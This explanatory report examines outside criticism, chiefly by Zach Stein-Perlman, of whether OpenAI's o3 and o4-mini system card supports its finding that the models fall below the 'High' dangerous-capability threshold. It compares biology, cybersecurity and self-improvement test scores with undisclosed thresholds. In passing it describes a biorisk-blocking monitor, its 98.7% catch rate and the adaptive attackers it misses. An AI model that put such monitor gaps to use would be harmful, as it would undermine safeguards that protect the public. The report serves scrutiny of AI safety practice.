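# Outside criticism of transparency in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card

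## What OpenAI decided about o3 and o4-mini, and what the system card is for

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. It trained them by reinforcement learning to work through a long internal chain of thought before they answer, and they can browse the web, run Python code and analyse images as they reason. OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* with them, a 33-page safety report dated 16 April, in which it announced that neither model had reached the level of dangerous capability it calls "High".

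Outside researchers disputed how well OpenAI had supported that conclusion. The main critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI had published test results, many of them strong, without explaining why they indicated safety or which results would have changed its conclusion. ("Eval" is short for evaluation, a test of a model.) He also objected that outsiders could see too little of the elicitation, which is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. o3 could have been safe even if OpenAI had not shown that it was.

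### What a system card is for

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its safety tests and the decisions based on them. OpenAI says system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", in a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Much of the o3 card covers ordinary product safety, such as how often the models refuse requests for illicit advice, how well they withstand prompts written to get round those refusals, and how often they invent facts about people. The dispute is about a later section, "Preparedness", which covers rarer and much larger harms.

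That heading refers to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks. OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April, one day before the date on the card, and o3 and o4-mini were the first models it released under the new version. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests models for three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research on itself).

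Version 2 also simplified the grading. OpenAI removed the levels "low" and "medium" because, it said, they had played no operational part in its work, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. There are no longer any grades below High, so a model that falls just short gets the same result as one that falls far short. OpenAI could therefore report that o3 was not High while writing in the o3 card that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

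OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly sets out what a system card should contain. For major deployments, OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each Tracked Category, "our reasoning for the deployment decision", and any other context that had been decisive. It reserved the right to redact or summarise, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. The commitment does not require OpenAI to publish the scores at which it would call a model High, but it does cover reasoning, so critics can judge the company's explanations against its own standard. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post of 18 April, Stein-Perlman called the commitment "nice" but added that it sounded like a plan to go on sharing what the company already shared, which he thought inadequate on both tests and elicitation.

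### What "High" means

OpenAI's definition of High and the consequences of reaching it differ by Tracked Category. The table gives the key phrases from the definitions.

| Tracked Category | What counts as High | What OpenAI must then have in place |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and so lets them "create known biological or chemical threats". The comparison is with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
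| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Examples are automation of "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" and automation of "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use |
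| AI self-improvement | The model has as much effect as if each researcher at OpenAI had gained a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The comparison is with the same researchers in 2024. | Security controls |

These definitions concern effects in the world, such as what a person with some technical training could build, what an attacker could automate, or how much faster a research staff would work, rather than test scores. Checking the biological definition directly would mean giving the model to people with basic training, giving a comparison group only the tools of 2021, and finding out whether the first group got meaningfully further towards a working weapon. Nobody can run that experiment to its end, and even a safe laboratory approximation is slow and expensive. A developer can more quickly ask the model questions, such as why a laboratory protocol failed, and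 compare its answers with those of specialists. But to judge from the score whether the model meets the definition, the developer also needs an argument about how much the tested knowledge would help a novice. The critics complain that OpenAI left this argument out.

The definitions themselves are also loose. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the biological threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. He found the cybersecurity threshold vague and worried about its emphasis on automation, since AI systems might enormously strengthen human attackers before they automated anything end to end. He was not worried about the self-improvement threshold, which he judged low enough that models below it "aren't scary". The ambiguity about novices seems the most damaging, because two careful reviewers with identical test results could reach opposite verdicts on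 a model if one considered only the ablest novices and the other considered typical ones.

### From test result to determination

OpenAI's framework describes how the company gets from test results to a verdict. Before deployment, OpenAI runs every covered model through a suite of automated tests called Scalable Evaluations, which measure "proxies" for the capability in the definition. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how they are interpreted, and sends the report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company.

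The group can then determine that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards. It can also determine that the model has not crossed one, which the framework expressly allows without further action if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", meaning evidence that takes longer and costs more to gather, such as attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help from the model, a wet-lab study, or an assessment by an independent evaluator.

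OpenAI writes that indicative results inform the determination, which also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence on how sound the tests are. A model may therefore be found "not High" because every score stayed below its indicative threshold, in which case the finding is close to routine. Or some scores may have crossed their thresholds and the group may have decided that other evidence outweighed them, in which case the finding depends on what that evidence was.

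The card does not make clear which of these happened with o3. OpenAI describes the tests, gives results, and reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and determined that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category. It does not list the indicative thresholds, or say whether any score crossed one or whether the group asked for a deep dive. It comes closest to an explanation in the biology summary, where it writes that the models can help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, and that the risk is limited because such experts "already have significant domain expertise". That is a reason to think that help to experts falls outside the definition of High. It does not explain why OpenAI thought the models could not yet give meaningful help to novices, whom the definition is about.

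The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, defined in the framework as the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision to deploy. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. A committee of the board of directors may review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Stein-Perlman expected little from these checks and advised readers to model OpenAI "as doing whatever leadership wants". This is a prediction about OpenAI, and he offered no evidence that leadership overrode anyone on o3. It helps explain why he put so much weight on published reasoning, since outsiders will want to check the argument themselves if the people who make a decision also choose who reviews it.

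The card lists five outside evaluators that had access to the models before release: METR, which tested autonomous capabilities; Apollo Research, which tested for deception; Pattern Labs, which tested cyberattack skills; and two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI included findings from the first three but none from the government institutes, the only listed evaluators asked to test biological capabilities. On biology, the card therefore gives only OpenAI's own results and verdict. The framework did not require more, since it provides for independent evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. Stein-Perlman noted that the previous version had promised audits by qualified third parties. He said OpenAI had ignored this commitment, and he called the new wording weaker but more honest.

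### What followed from "not High"

The determination exempted OpenAI from several requirements. If either model had reached High in biology or cybersecurity, the company would have needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing the model, and it would have had to justify them in a Safeguards Report. Such a report maps each way the harm could occur to the measures against it, gives evidence that those measures work, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group must then judge whether the safeguards are enough. OpenAI would also have had to meet its security standard for High models and publish information about the safeguards.

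OpenAI said that o3 and o4-mini "did not trigger a Safeguards Report" because they fell below the threshold. The company still put some protections in place. The most specific was a reasoning model that monitors for biological and chemical risk and can block a response. To test it, OpenAI simulated the blocking on 309 unsafe conversations that its red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack the model) had flagged in roughly a thousand hours of work. The monitor missed four, a detection rate of 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation left out attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and said that it relied on human monitoring for those. Other measures included filtering harmful material from the training data, training the models to refuse high-risk biological requests, and monitoring for serious cyber threats.

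This was consistent with the framework, under which OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold". It is fair to credit OpenAI for not waiting for a formal finding when it believed its models were close to the threshold. But the safeguards were voluntary, and below High the framework does not require an estimate of the remaining risk or a finding by the Safety Advisory Group that the protections are sufficient, so the card contains neither. If OpenAI was wrong to rate the models below High, they were released without a required assessment, although a working monitor was in place.

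The finding also affects later models. OpenAI says in a footnote to the framework that models it distils or fine-tunes from one already found to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. On its announcement page for the card, OpenAI (2025) links to addenda for two systems derived from o3, which are its coding agent, Codex, and a version of its web-browsing agent, Operator, that runs on o3.

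OpenAI has not revised the determination, though the current web version of the card marks the system as no longer in production and includes a section on chain-of-thought evaluations added on 24 April 2026. The company's view of its newer models changed much sooner. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in June 2025 that he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), another post by Stein-Perlman, reports that by August OpenAI and three competitors were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. o3 therefore came out near the end of the period in which a developer could argue that a model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities. When a developer argues this, the quality of the capability tests,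 and of the reasoning from them, matters most.

### Zach Stein-Perlman and his two sites

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. The site lists actions that leading AI developers could take to improve safety and rates the developers on them. He ran it alone, and *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated with any organisation. He followed the o3 release closely. The list of posts on his *AI Lab Watch* blog dates his reading of the new framework to 18 April 2025, two days after the date on the card, and his main critique to 9 June. On 26 May he announced a new scorecard and a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examines whether the results of companies' published dangerous-capability tests support the companies' conclusions.

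He already distrusted OpenAI when he read the card. In his post on the framework, he called the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and accused it of abandoning promises whenever that was convenient. The June critique makes similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His distrust is a reason to check his claims, but not to dismiss them, because the central claim is about what OpenAI included and left out, which anyone can verify by reading the card.

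When a commenter asked what followed from his critique, Stein-Perlman wrote that dangerous-capability tests may not matter much, since he did not expect their results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions about training and release. He said he had made the site because the tests are a crucial part of companies' preparations for very dangerous models, because he thought the companies were running and interpreting them poorly, and because the experts who knew this had not written it up. Of the changes he wanted companies to make, he conceded that better elicitation and "hard accountability" would be costly, but wrote that reporting the results, explaining how the company interprets them and stating what would change its mind "should be easy".

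## The criticism that the biology results had no stated bar

A missing explanation matters most in biology, the only category in which OpenAI described its models as close to High. OpenAI based its statement that the models were "on the cusp" of helping novices on "several of our biology evaluations". Someone at OpenAI must therefore have had a view of where the threshold was on those tests and how far below it the models were, but the card doesn't state the threshold.

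In his June critique, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not explained how it drew this conclusion from the scores, what scores would have changed it, or how it converted scores into uplift. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with the person's other resources. He had made the objection in almost the same words in May, when he announced AI Safety Claims Analysis.

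### The argument at full strength

OpenAI published nothing that connects a score on its biology tests to a verdict. If o3 had scored ten percentage points higher on every test, OpenAI could still have written that its models were on the cusp, and no reader could have shown that it was wrong. Outsiders could learn something about the model from the results, but they could not see how the results supported OpenAI's conclusion that it was below High.

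To make the connection, OpenAI might have argued that a model which can repair four in ten faulty protocols would still leave a beginner stuck too often to grow a virus. It would also have had to state the score at which that argument stopped holding. Without that reasoning and a cutoff score, a biologist who thinks OpenAI misjudged o3 has nothing specific to dispute.

Stein-Perlman also thought the results looked bad for OpenAI's conclusion. On the first of the four tests, o3 did well enough for OpenAI to call the test nearly saturated, and on the rest, he wrote, it "matches or substantially outperforms the expert human baseline". He thought the results "seem to suggest" that o3 had dangerous biological capabilities and "certainly don't seem to rule it out". His criticism depends only on the second, weaker claim. OpenAI claimed that o3 was below High, so if the results are merely inconclusive,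 it needs some further argument, and readers can fairly ask to see it.

### An earlier analysis of o1-preview

Luca Righetti had raised the same problem in the autumn of 2024 about o1-preview, a predecessor of o3. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. OpenAI held that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory study of the question when it released the model, and it relied on three multiple-choice tests as substitutes.

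For each test, Righetti asked whether it was clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work, and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. If both are true, the test rules out the danger, because a model that cannot do the easier task cannot do the harder one either. If the model passes, the result shows very little, because the model may still fail at the harder task.

Righetti found no test for which both answers were clearly yes. On ProtocolQA, in which the model must troubleshoot a laboratory protocol containing a planted error, the final o1-preview scored 81%, while experts with internet access had scored about 79%. On a test of tacit knowledge (know-how that specialists seldom write down), a near-final version scored 69.1%, and OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. The model did score below experts on Cloning Scenarios, a set of multi-step problems in assembling DNA,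 by 39.4% to 60%. But the experts had specialised software that the model lacked, and the problems came from professional research, so a model might fail them and still be useful to a novice. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make his analysis possible.

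By December 2024 OpenAI had filled some of these gaps, whether or not in response to him. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), it rewrote ProtocolQA so that models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one, and gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. It also published human baselines for the tacit-knowledge test, where the median expert scored 57%. All the models it tested beat that figure, including o1-preview, so Righetti had been right to suspect that a score of 69% might already be at expert level. Readers of the o3 card therefore had human baselines that he had lacked, but still no statement of what it would mean for a model to beat one.

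### The four tests

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3 and o4-mini. It tested both the launch candidates and "helpful-only" versions, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests so that refusals would not hide ability. The helpful-only results are the most relevant to whether a model reaches a capability threshold, because a person who got around the refusals could use the underlying ability.

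In the card's text, OpenAI mostly describes o3's scores relative to a human baseline. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* gives exact figures for deep research, a web-browsing research agent that took the same tests a little earlier. The table shows them beside o3's results.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | o3 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on five stages of making a biological threat, which an AI model grades against a rubric | None given | Helpful-only version above 20% in every stage; launch version refuses operational planning | Above 20% in every stage before safety training |
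| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct choice | Average: 40% | Above 40% | 55% to 62% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions on repairing faulty protocols | Median: 42%. Consensus: 54% | Helpful-only version with browsing between 42% and 54%; all others below 42% | 27% to 28% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions that OpenAI never published | 80th-percentile expert: 63%. Consensus: 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 68% to 72% |

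The long-form questions cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. OpenAI said this test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it would soon be unable to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The company also said that the helpful-only models seemed able to put together relevant information at all five stages. "Above 20%" is an odd way to describe scores on a nearly saturated test. OpenAI probably chose that floor because of the ideation stage, on which every model in the o1 card had done poorly.

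Righetti had noticed that OpenAI reported human scores on questions of this kind in August 2024. Experts with internet access scored 30% to 50%. Novices scored 20% to 30% with the internet alone and 50% to 70% with help from GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than o3. He warned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading since then. The o3 card does not compare novices with and without a model, although such a comparison is much closer to the definition of High than a model's score on its own.

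OpenAI's other figures narrow the range for o3 on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI reported that browsing added 7% to the launch version's score. This evidently means 7 percentage points, because OpenAI used "4%" in the deep research card for the difference between 68% and 72%. Every version of o3 scored above 63% and none above 80%, so the launch version scored between 70% and 80% with browsing and between 63% and 73% without it.

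### Individual experts and pooled experts

OpenAI gave five human baselines across the last three tests. o3's best scores beat the average on virology, the median on ProtocolQA and the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge, but o3 fell short of the consensus on both tests that had one. Stein-Perlman wrote of "the expert human baseline", as if there were only one, which obscures this difference. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated a consensus, but the term suggests the score a group of experts would get by pooling their answers. On that reading, o3 performed at least as well as a typical individual expert but worse than a panel. Stein-Perlman's summary in May, that the tests suggested models more capable than human experts, was too broad.

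Virology is his best example, though that is because OpenAI's comparison with humans is weak. OpenAI calls the 40% figure an "average human baseline" but does not identify the people who took the test. Every model it tested scored higher, including GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported that o1 scored 59% on these questions, 18 points above GPT-4o, which puts GPT-4o at about 41%. Anyone who treats a score above 40% as a sign of danger would have to treat GPT-4o's score the same way, yet OpenAI had rated that model's risk in this area as low. OpenAI can therefore hardly have been treating 40% as the bar for High, and the purpose of the comparison remains unclear.

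On ProtocolQA his claim mostly fails. Only the helpful-only o3 with browsing reached the median, and nothing reached the consensus. "Matches" is about right for that one version, since the test is too small to separate close scores. If we treat the 108 questions as a random sample of possible questions, a score of 42% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 108) ≈ 0.09). OpenAI's own confidence intervals are narrower because they mainly reflect how a model's answers vary when it repeats the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged that this can understate the uncertainty. It also warned that online discussion of the original ProtocolQA might have helped the models, in which case the true score would be lower.

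The ProtocolQA result is nonetheless awkward for OpenAI. After the best version of deep research scored 28%, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. The best version of o3 scored at least 14 points more on the same questions, and OpenAI repeated the sentence, citing the deep research card. Perhaps 14 points on ProtocolQA make little difference to a novice, or other evidence offset the increase. Readers cannot tell which, because OpenAI described both models as "on the cusp" and did not quantify how far either was from helping novices.

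### A bar at 63% or a bar at 80%

The tacit-knowledge test shows how much the lack of a stated bar matters. Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI wrote its questions to be obscure to outsiders. To answer them, a person would have to know people in the field, track down a paper's authors, or have tried the protocol. OpenAI chose areas where a lack of tacit knowledge would hold up someone trying to make a biological threat. Since OpenAI never published the questions, a model could not have found the answers online.

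OpenAI printed two scores that could have been the bar for High, but named neither as the bar. One was the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, which o3 passed, by at least seven points with browsing. The other was the consensus score of 80%, which o3 did not reach. A third candidate is the median expert's 57% from the o1 card, which OpenAI replaced with the 80th-percentile figure in the deep research card without saying why. Whether o3 met the bar for High therefore depends on which score is used, and OpenAI either did not choose one or did not disclose its choice.

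Judged by the definition of High alone, 63% seems closer to the right bar than 80%. The definition concerns a novice who would otherwise have only the tools of 2021. Four in five of the experts scored no better than 63%. A novice who could put questions at any hour to an adviser who outscored those four would probably be much better off than one with a search engine, and it is hard to see why the adviser should also have to outscore a panel.

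There are reasonable arguments for a higher bar. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than coming up with it, and a novice may not know which question to ask or may lack the manual skill to act on the reply. One reader similarly argued under Stein-Perlman's June post that very demanding standards are probably necessary because current tests do not require long-term memory or continual learning, which account for much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. These are reasons to discount a high score on a written test. But if someone discounts it so heavily that no score counts as evidence of danger, the test can inform the decision only when a model does badly, and by April 2025 OpenAI's models no longer did badly on this one.

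Righetti's two questions raise the same difficulty for all four tests. The long-form questions were close to saturation, and o3 scored above the human average on virology and ahead of most individual experts on tacit knowledge. ProtocolQA is the closest to a failure, but even there one version of o3 matched the median scientist. Even if all four tests are easier than helping a novice, none of the results is a clear failure, so none rules out the danger.

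### How the explanation got shorter

For earlier models, OpenAI had given reasons as well as scores. The o1 card repeated its argument about o1-preview, that a model cannot replace the practical laboratory skills a novice lacks. Righetti thought the tests did not establish this, but a laboratory study could check it. The biology summaries in the deep research and o3 cards omit the argument. The o3 card keeps only the remark about the limited risk of helping people who are already experts.

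OpenAI replaced the argument in the deep research card with a judgement from outside experts. After limited use of the model and a look at the test results, they indicated that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" to create biological threats. This addresses the question more directly than any multiple-choice score, but it is a weak assurance, because a model could fall well short of fully enabling the average novice and still give meaningful help, or could fully enable an unusually able novice. OpenAI reported no such expert judgement for o3.

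The range of evidence shrank as well. The o1 card lists ten chemical and biological tests, against the four in the o3 card. Among those that disappeared were some in which people had used or judged the model:

- Six biology experts spent a week answering long-form questions with o1's help. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet, and two said that it had supplied information they would not have found online.
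- In thousands of paired comparisons, 46 biology experts judged o1's answers against those of other experts. The version without safety training won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory.
- Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, tried to design novel chemical and biological threats with o1. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios as medium risk, 12 as low and none as high.

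OpenAI came closest to applying a stated bar in biology in the exercise with Signature Science, because the specialists rated the model's performance directly against the company's risk levels. But the exercise covered novel threats, while the High level in version 2 of the framework depends on known ones. OpenAI repeated the exercise for deep research with 31 scenarios, and again none was rated high, but it included no such exercise in the o3 card.

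### Thresholds that OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI did have thresholds for individual tests. In the o1 card, it called them "indicator" thresholds and treated a score near a threshold as a reason for further analysis. Version 2 of the framework continues this practice with "indicative thresholds." Stein-Perlman's complaint is therefore at least as much about disclosure as about method, since OpenAI could have printed an existing threshold beside each result.

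A later release hints at where the biology thresholds lay. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone can download and modify the model. Before the release, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that this version is notably strong on written questions about biological knowledge and harm, but "does not yet meet high indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging tasks". OpenAI still gave no number for these thresholds, but it identified the kind of test on which the model fell short, which it had not done for o3.

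If OpenAI applied the same reasoning in April, ProtocolQA was probably the test that kept o3 below High, and its threshold was above the median scientist's 42%, perhaps at the consensus baseline of 54%. That would make the determination easier to understand, but it would also mean that the determination rested heavily on 108 questions from a published dataset, with a margin of error almost as wide as the gap between the two baselines. This is guesswork based on the card for a different model, and OpenAI could confirm or refute it in one sentence.

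The gpt-oss release also shows that OpenAI could explain more when reviewers pressed it. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio (the biosecurity organisation that supplied the virology questions) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It says that it explained more clearly what signal each test provides, specified expert baselines, and added a new protocol-debugging test free of contamination. It has made no such additions for o3. The biology section of the card's web edition, which OpenAI updated in April 2026, still has no thresholds.

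### What question tests can show about weapons

Stating a bar is of limited use if the test itself is uninformative, and written tests may reveal little about bioweapons risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the practices of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They found the same asymmetry that Righetti had relied on: a model that does poorly on biology questions probably adds little risk, but the implication of a good result is "highly ambiguous".

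Some of their reasons apply directly to the tests in the o3 card. The original ProtocolQA consists of public protocols into which its makers inserted artificial errors. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could consult the correct protocol, so it is unclear what the test measures. Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge generally miss the physical skill that people acquire only by handling cells and equipment. No written test covers access to a well-equipped virology laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill and noted that many people already have laboratory access. But they accepted that written tests do not answer these objections.

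Ho and Berg gave more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's published set of difficult laboratory questions. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, the highest of any model tested. They thought that outscoring experts on such a practical test lent special credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, but they were still wary of inferring uplift from any test of this format.

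Ho and Berg concluded that existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the danger is plausible and hard to rule out. This supports Stein-Perlman's complaint that o3's scores do not rule out dangerous capability, but undercuts his inference that they suggest it, since strong scores are ambiguous. Ho and Berg agree with him almost entirely about explicit thresholds. They found no clear test-specific risk threshold in the evaluations by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and observed that the biology section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

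If strong results are ambiguous, the decision depends on how the developer handles uncertainty. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, faced this with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the relevant level of danger and switched on stronger protections as a precaution, which Ho and Berg considered largely justified. OpenAI reached a finding of "not High" from comparable results. A developer may reasonably require positive evidence of danger before it declares a threshold crossed, and OpenAI's argument for weighing the evidence as a whole may justify the finding. But the o3 card does not make clear whether OpenAI followed that policy in biology or instead required evidence of safety before ruling the threshold out.

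Secrecy about weapons explains some of the missing detail. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing the content of certain tests could help attackers, and they recognised that the trade-off is difficult, but they also noted that companies often leave out details that seem important and harmless to publish. The threshold for an unpublished test is surely one of these details, because knowing that OpenAI would worry at a score of 63% rather than 80% wouldn't help anyone grow a pathogen.

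The harder problem is that nobody had measured how scores convert into uplift. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company was still investing in laboratory studies of how well novices perform harmless stand-in tasks. Any bar it had published for o3 would have been an informed guess. Anthropic's experience suggests that a guess is still worth publishing, because outsiders can then challenge the number. In a trial of planning for bioweapons acquisition, Anthropic set one threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg pointed out that this group scored 25%, so the threshold came to 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Stein-Perlman called the threshold in Anthropic's uplift experiment absurd.

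## The same criticism applied to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement

OpenAI explained its verdict better in cybersecurity than in biology. In its summary of the category, OpenAI wrote that neither o3 nor o4-mini could "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges or complete an attack on a simulated network unless testers supplied part of the solution. Readers cannot check the first claim because OpenAI did not publish the score that would have counted as sufficient. The network result is easier to assess because the models failed outright. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that the models "perform poorly" on realistic research work but did not say how well they would need to perform to reach High.

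### The hacking challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover hidden text called the flag. OpenAI collected more than 100 public challenges in areas such as web applications, cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs. Its in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels of difficulty. Every collegiate and professional challenge requires combining at least two steps, so copying a textbook example is not enough. OpenAI gave the models a computer with standard security tools and counted a challenge as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

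OpenAI reported the results for o3 and o4-mini without web browsing, because a model with browsing can look up published answers. The table compares them with OpenAI's figures for deep research, the agent it had tested shortly before. Deep research runs on an early version of o3, so the comparison is between closely related systems.

| Level | o3 | o4-mini | Deep research without browsing | Deep research with browsing |
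|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 89% | 80% | 82% | 92% |
| Collegiate | 68% | 55% | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 59% | 41% | 47% | 70% |

Without browsing, o3 beat deep research at every level. OpenAI's *Deep research*, the web edition of that agent's system card, describes the agent as the company's first model to be rated "Medium" risk in cybersecurity. Version 2 of the framework had no Medium level, so o3's rating could not reflect its improvement over deep research.

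OpenAI writes in the o3 card that it compares these scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework". But the sections on the Tracked Categories and on measuring capabilities in version 2 of the framework contain no numerical threshold for capture-the-flag challenges or any other test.

The sentence about thresholds also predates version 2 of the framework, since OpenAI used the same words in the deep research card under version 1. In that card, OpenAI also reported that deep research met the "medium indicator threshold" but not the one for High, with or without browsing. The o3 card has no such statement beside the scores, though "sufficiently succeed" presumably summarizes the same comparison. If so, OpenAI compared o3's 59% with a threshold and found it too low, which is more than it disclosed about any single biology test. Readers still cannot tell how far o3 fell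 short.

The earlier card allows a rough estimate of the threshold for High. OpenAI did not rate deep research High, even though it scored 70% on the professional challenges and 91% on the collegiate ones. If the threshold was a professional score, it was therefore above 70%, and if OpenAI kept that threshold in April, o3 was more than 11 points short. Both assumptions could be wrong, since OpenAI may have combined the scores from the three levels, and it replaced the framework between the two releases.

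### Stein-Perlman's 70%

Stein-Perlman made his argument about cybersecurity in June, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. His announcement of AI Safety Claims Analysis in May, *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals* (2025), had criticised OpenAI only on biology. In June he quoted both of the company's reasons and replied that deep research "gets 70% on the Professional CTFs", while OpenAI "doesn't say what performance would indicate dangerous capabilities". ("CTF" stands for capture the flag.)

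The 70% score Stein-Perlman cited was deep research's, while o3 scored 59%. He used the higher score because he was disputing OpenAI's claim about its models in general. He argued that one of them had already solved most of the professional challenges without OpenAI rating it High.

He also wrote that deep research achieved this "without being allowed to use the internet", but in the text of the deep research card, OpenAI gives 70% for the agent with browsing and 47% without it. He may have meant a version without safety training, whose settings OpenAI adjusted to improve its results without browsing, but the text gives no score for that version.

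The discrepancy matters because browsing inflated the results. OpenAI found many attempts in which deep research had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in published accounts of the same challenge. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the agent's single-try success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional challenges and from 56.8% to 39% on the collegiate ones, and browsing made no measurable difference. Stein-Perlman would have done better to cite o3's 59%, which is lower but came from a model that could not browse. That is still a majority of the professional challenges, and OpenAI did not say what score would be worrying.

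OpenAI had a good argument for not worrying about high scores on capture-the-flag challenges, but it made the argument in the deep research card and left it out of the o3 card. A capture-the-flag player attempts one well-defined task at little or no risk, has a hint about how to approach it, and knows a weakness exists. A real attacker has to link several vulnerabilities over a long operation, avoid the defences, and work out which of many weaknesses matter. A model could therefore do very well on the challenges and still be unable to run a real attack.

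This argument is hard to reconcile with the o3 verdict, though. As with the tacit-knowledge test in biology, heavily discounting high scores makes the challenges useful only when a model does badly, and o3 did not. OpenAI needed either a threshold, with a reason for setting it above 59%, or a different kind of test.

### The two simulated networks

In the deep research card, OpenAI had promised a different kind of test, a realistic environment in which a model would have to carry out a whole operation. It introduced one with o3, called Cyber Range, which has two scenarios. The larger imitates a small online retailer's network, with several machines and a cloud store holding the sensitive data that the model must reach. The smaller has only two machines. OpenAI deliberately made it easier and acknowledged that it lacks realism.

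OpenAI ran each scenario in three ways: with only the goal and a means of access, with added hints in the form of a rough plan, and with partially written code for solving the scenario. No model solved either network unaided or with hints. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both, and two earlier models, o1 and o3-mini, solved the smaller one.

OpenAI also tracked intermediate milestones, but warned that they measure progress only roughly. The models did not get far alone on the retailer's network, but o3 and o4-mini got considerably further with hints. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every milestone without help and failed only at the final step.

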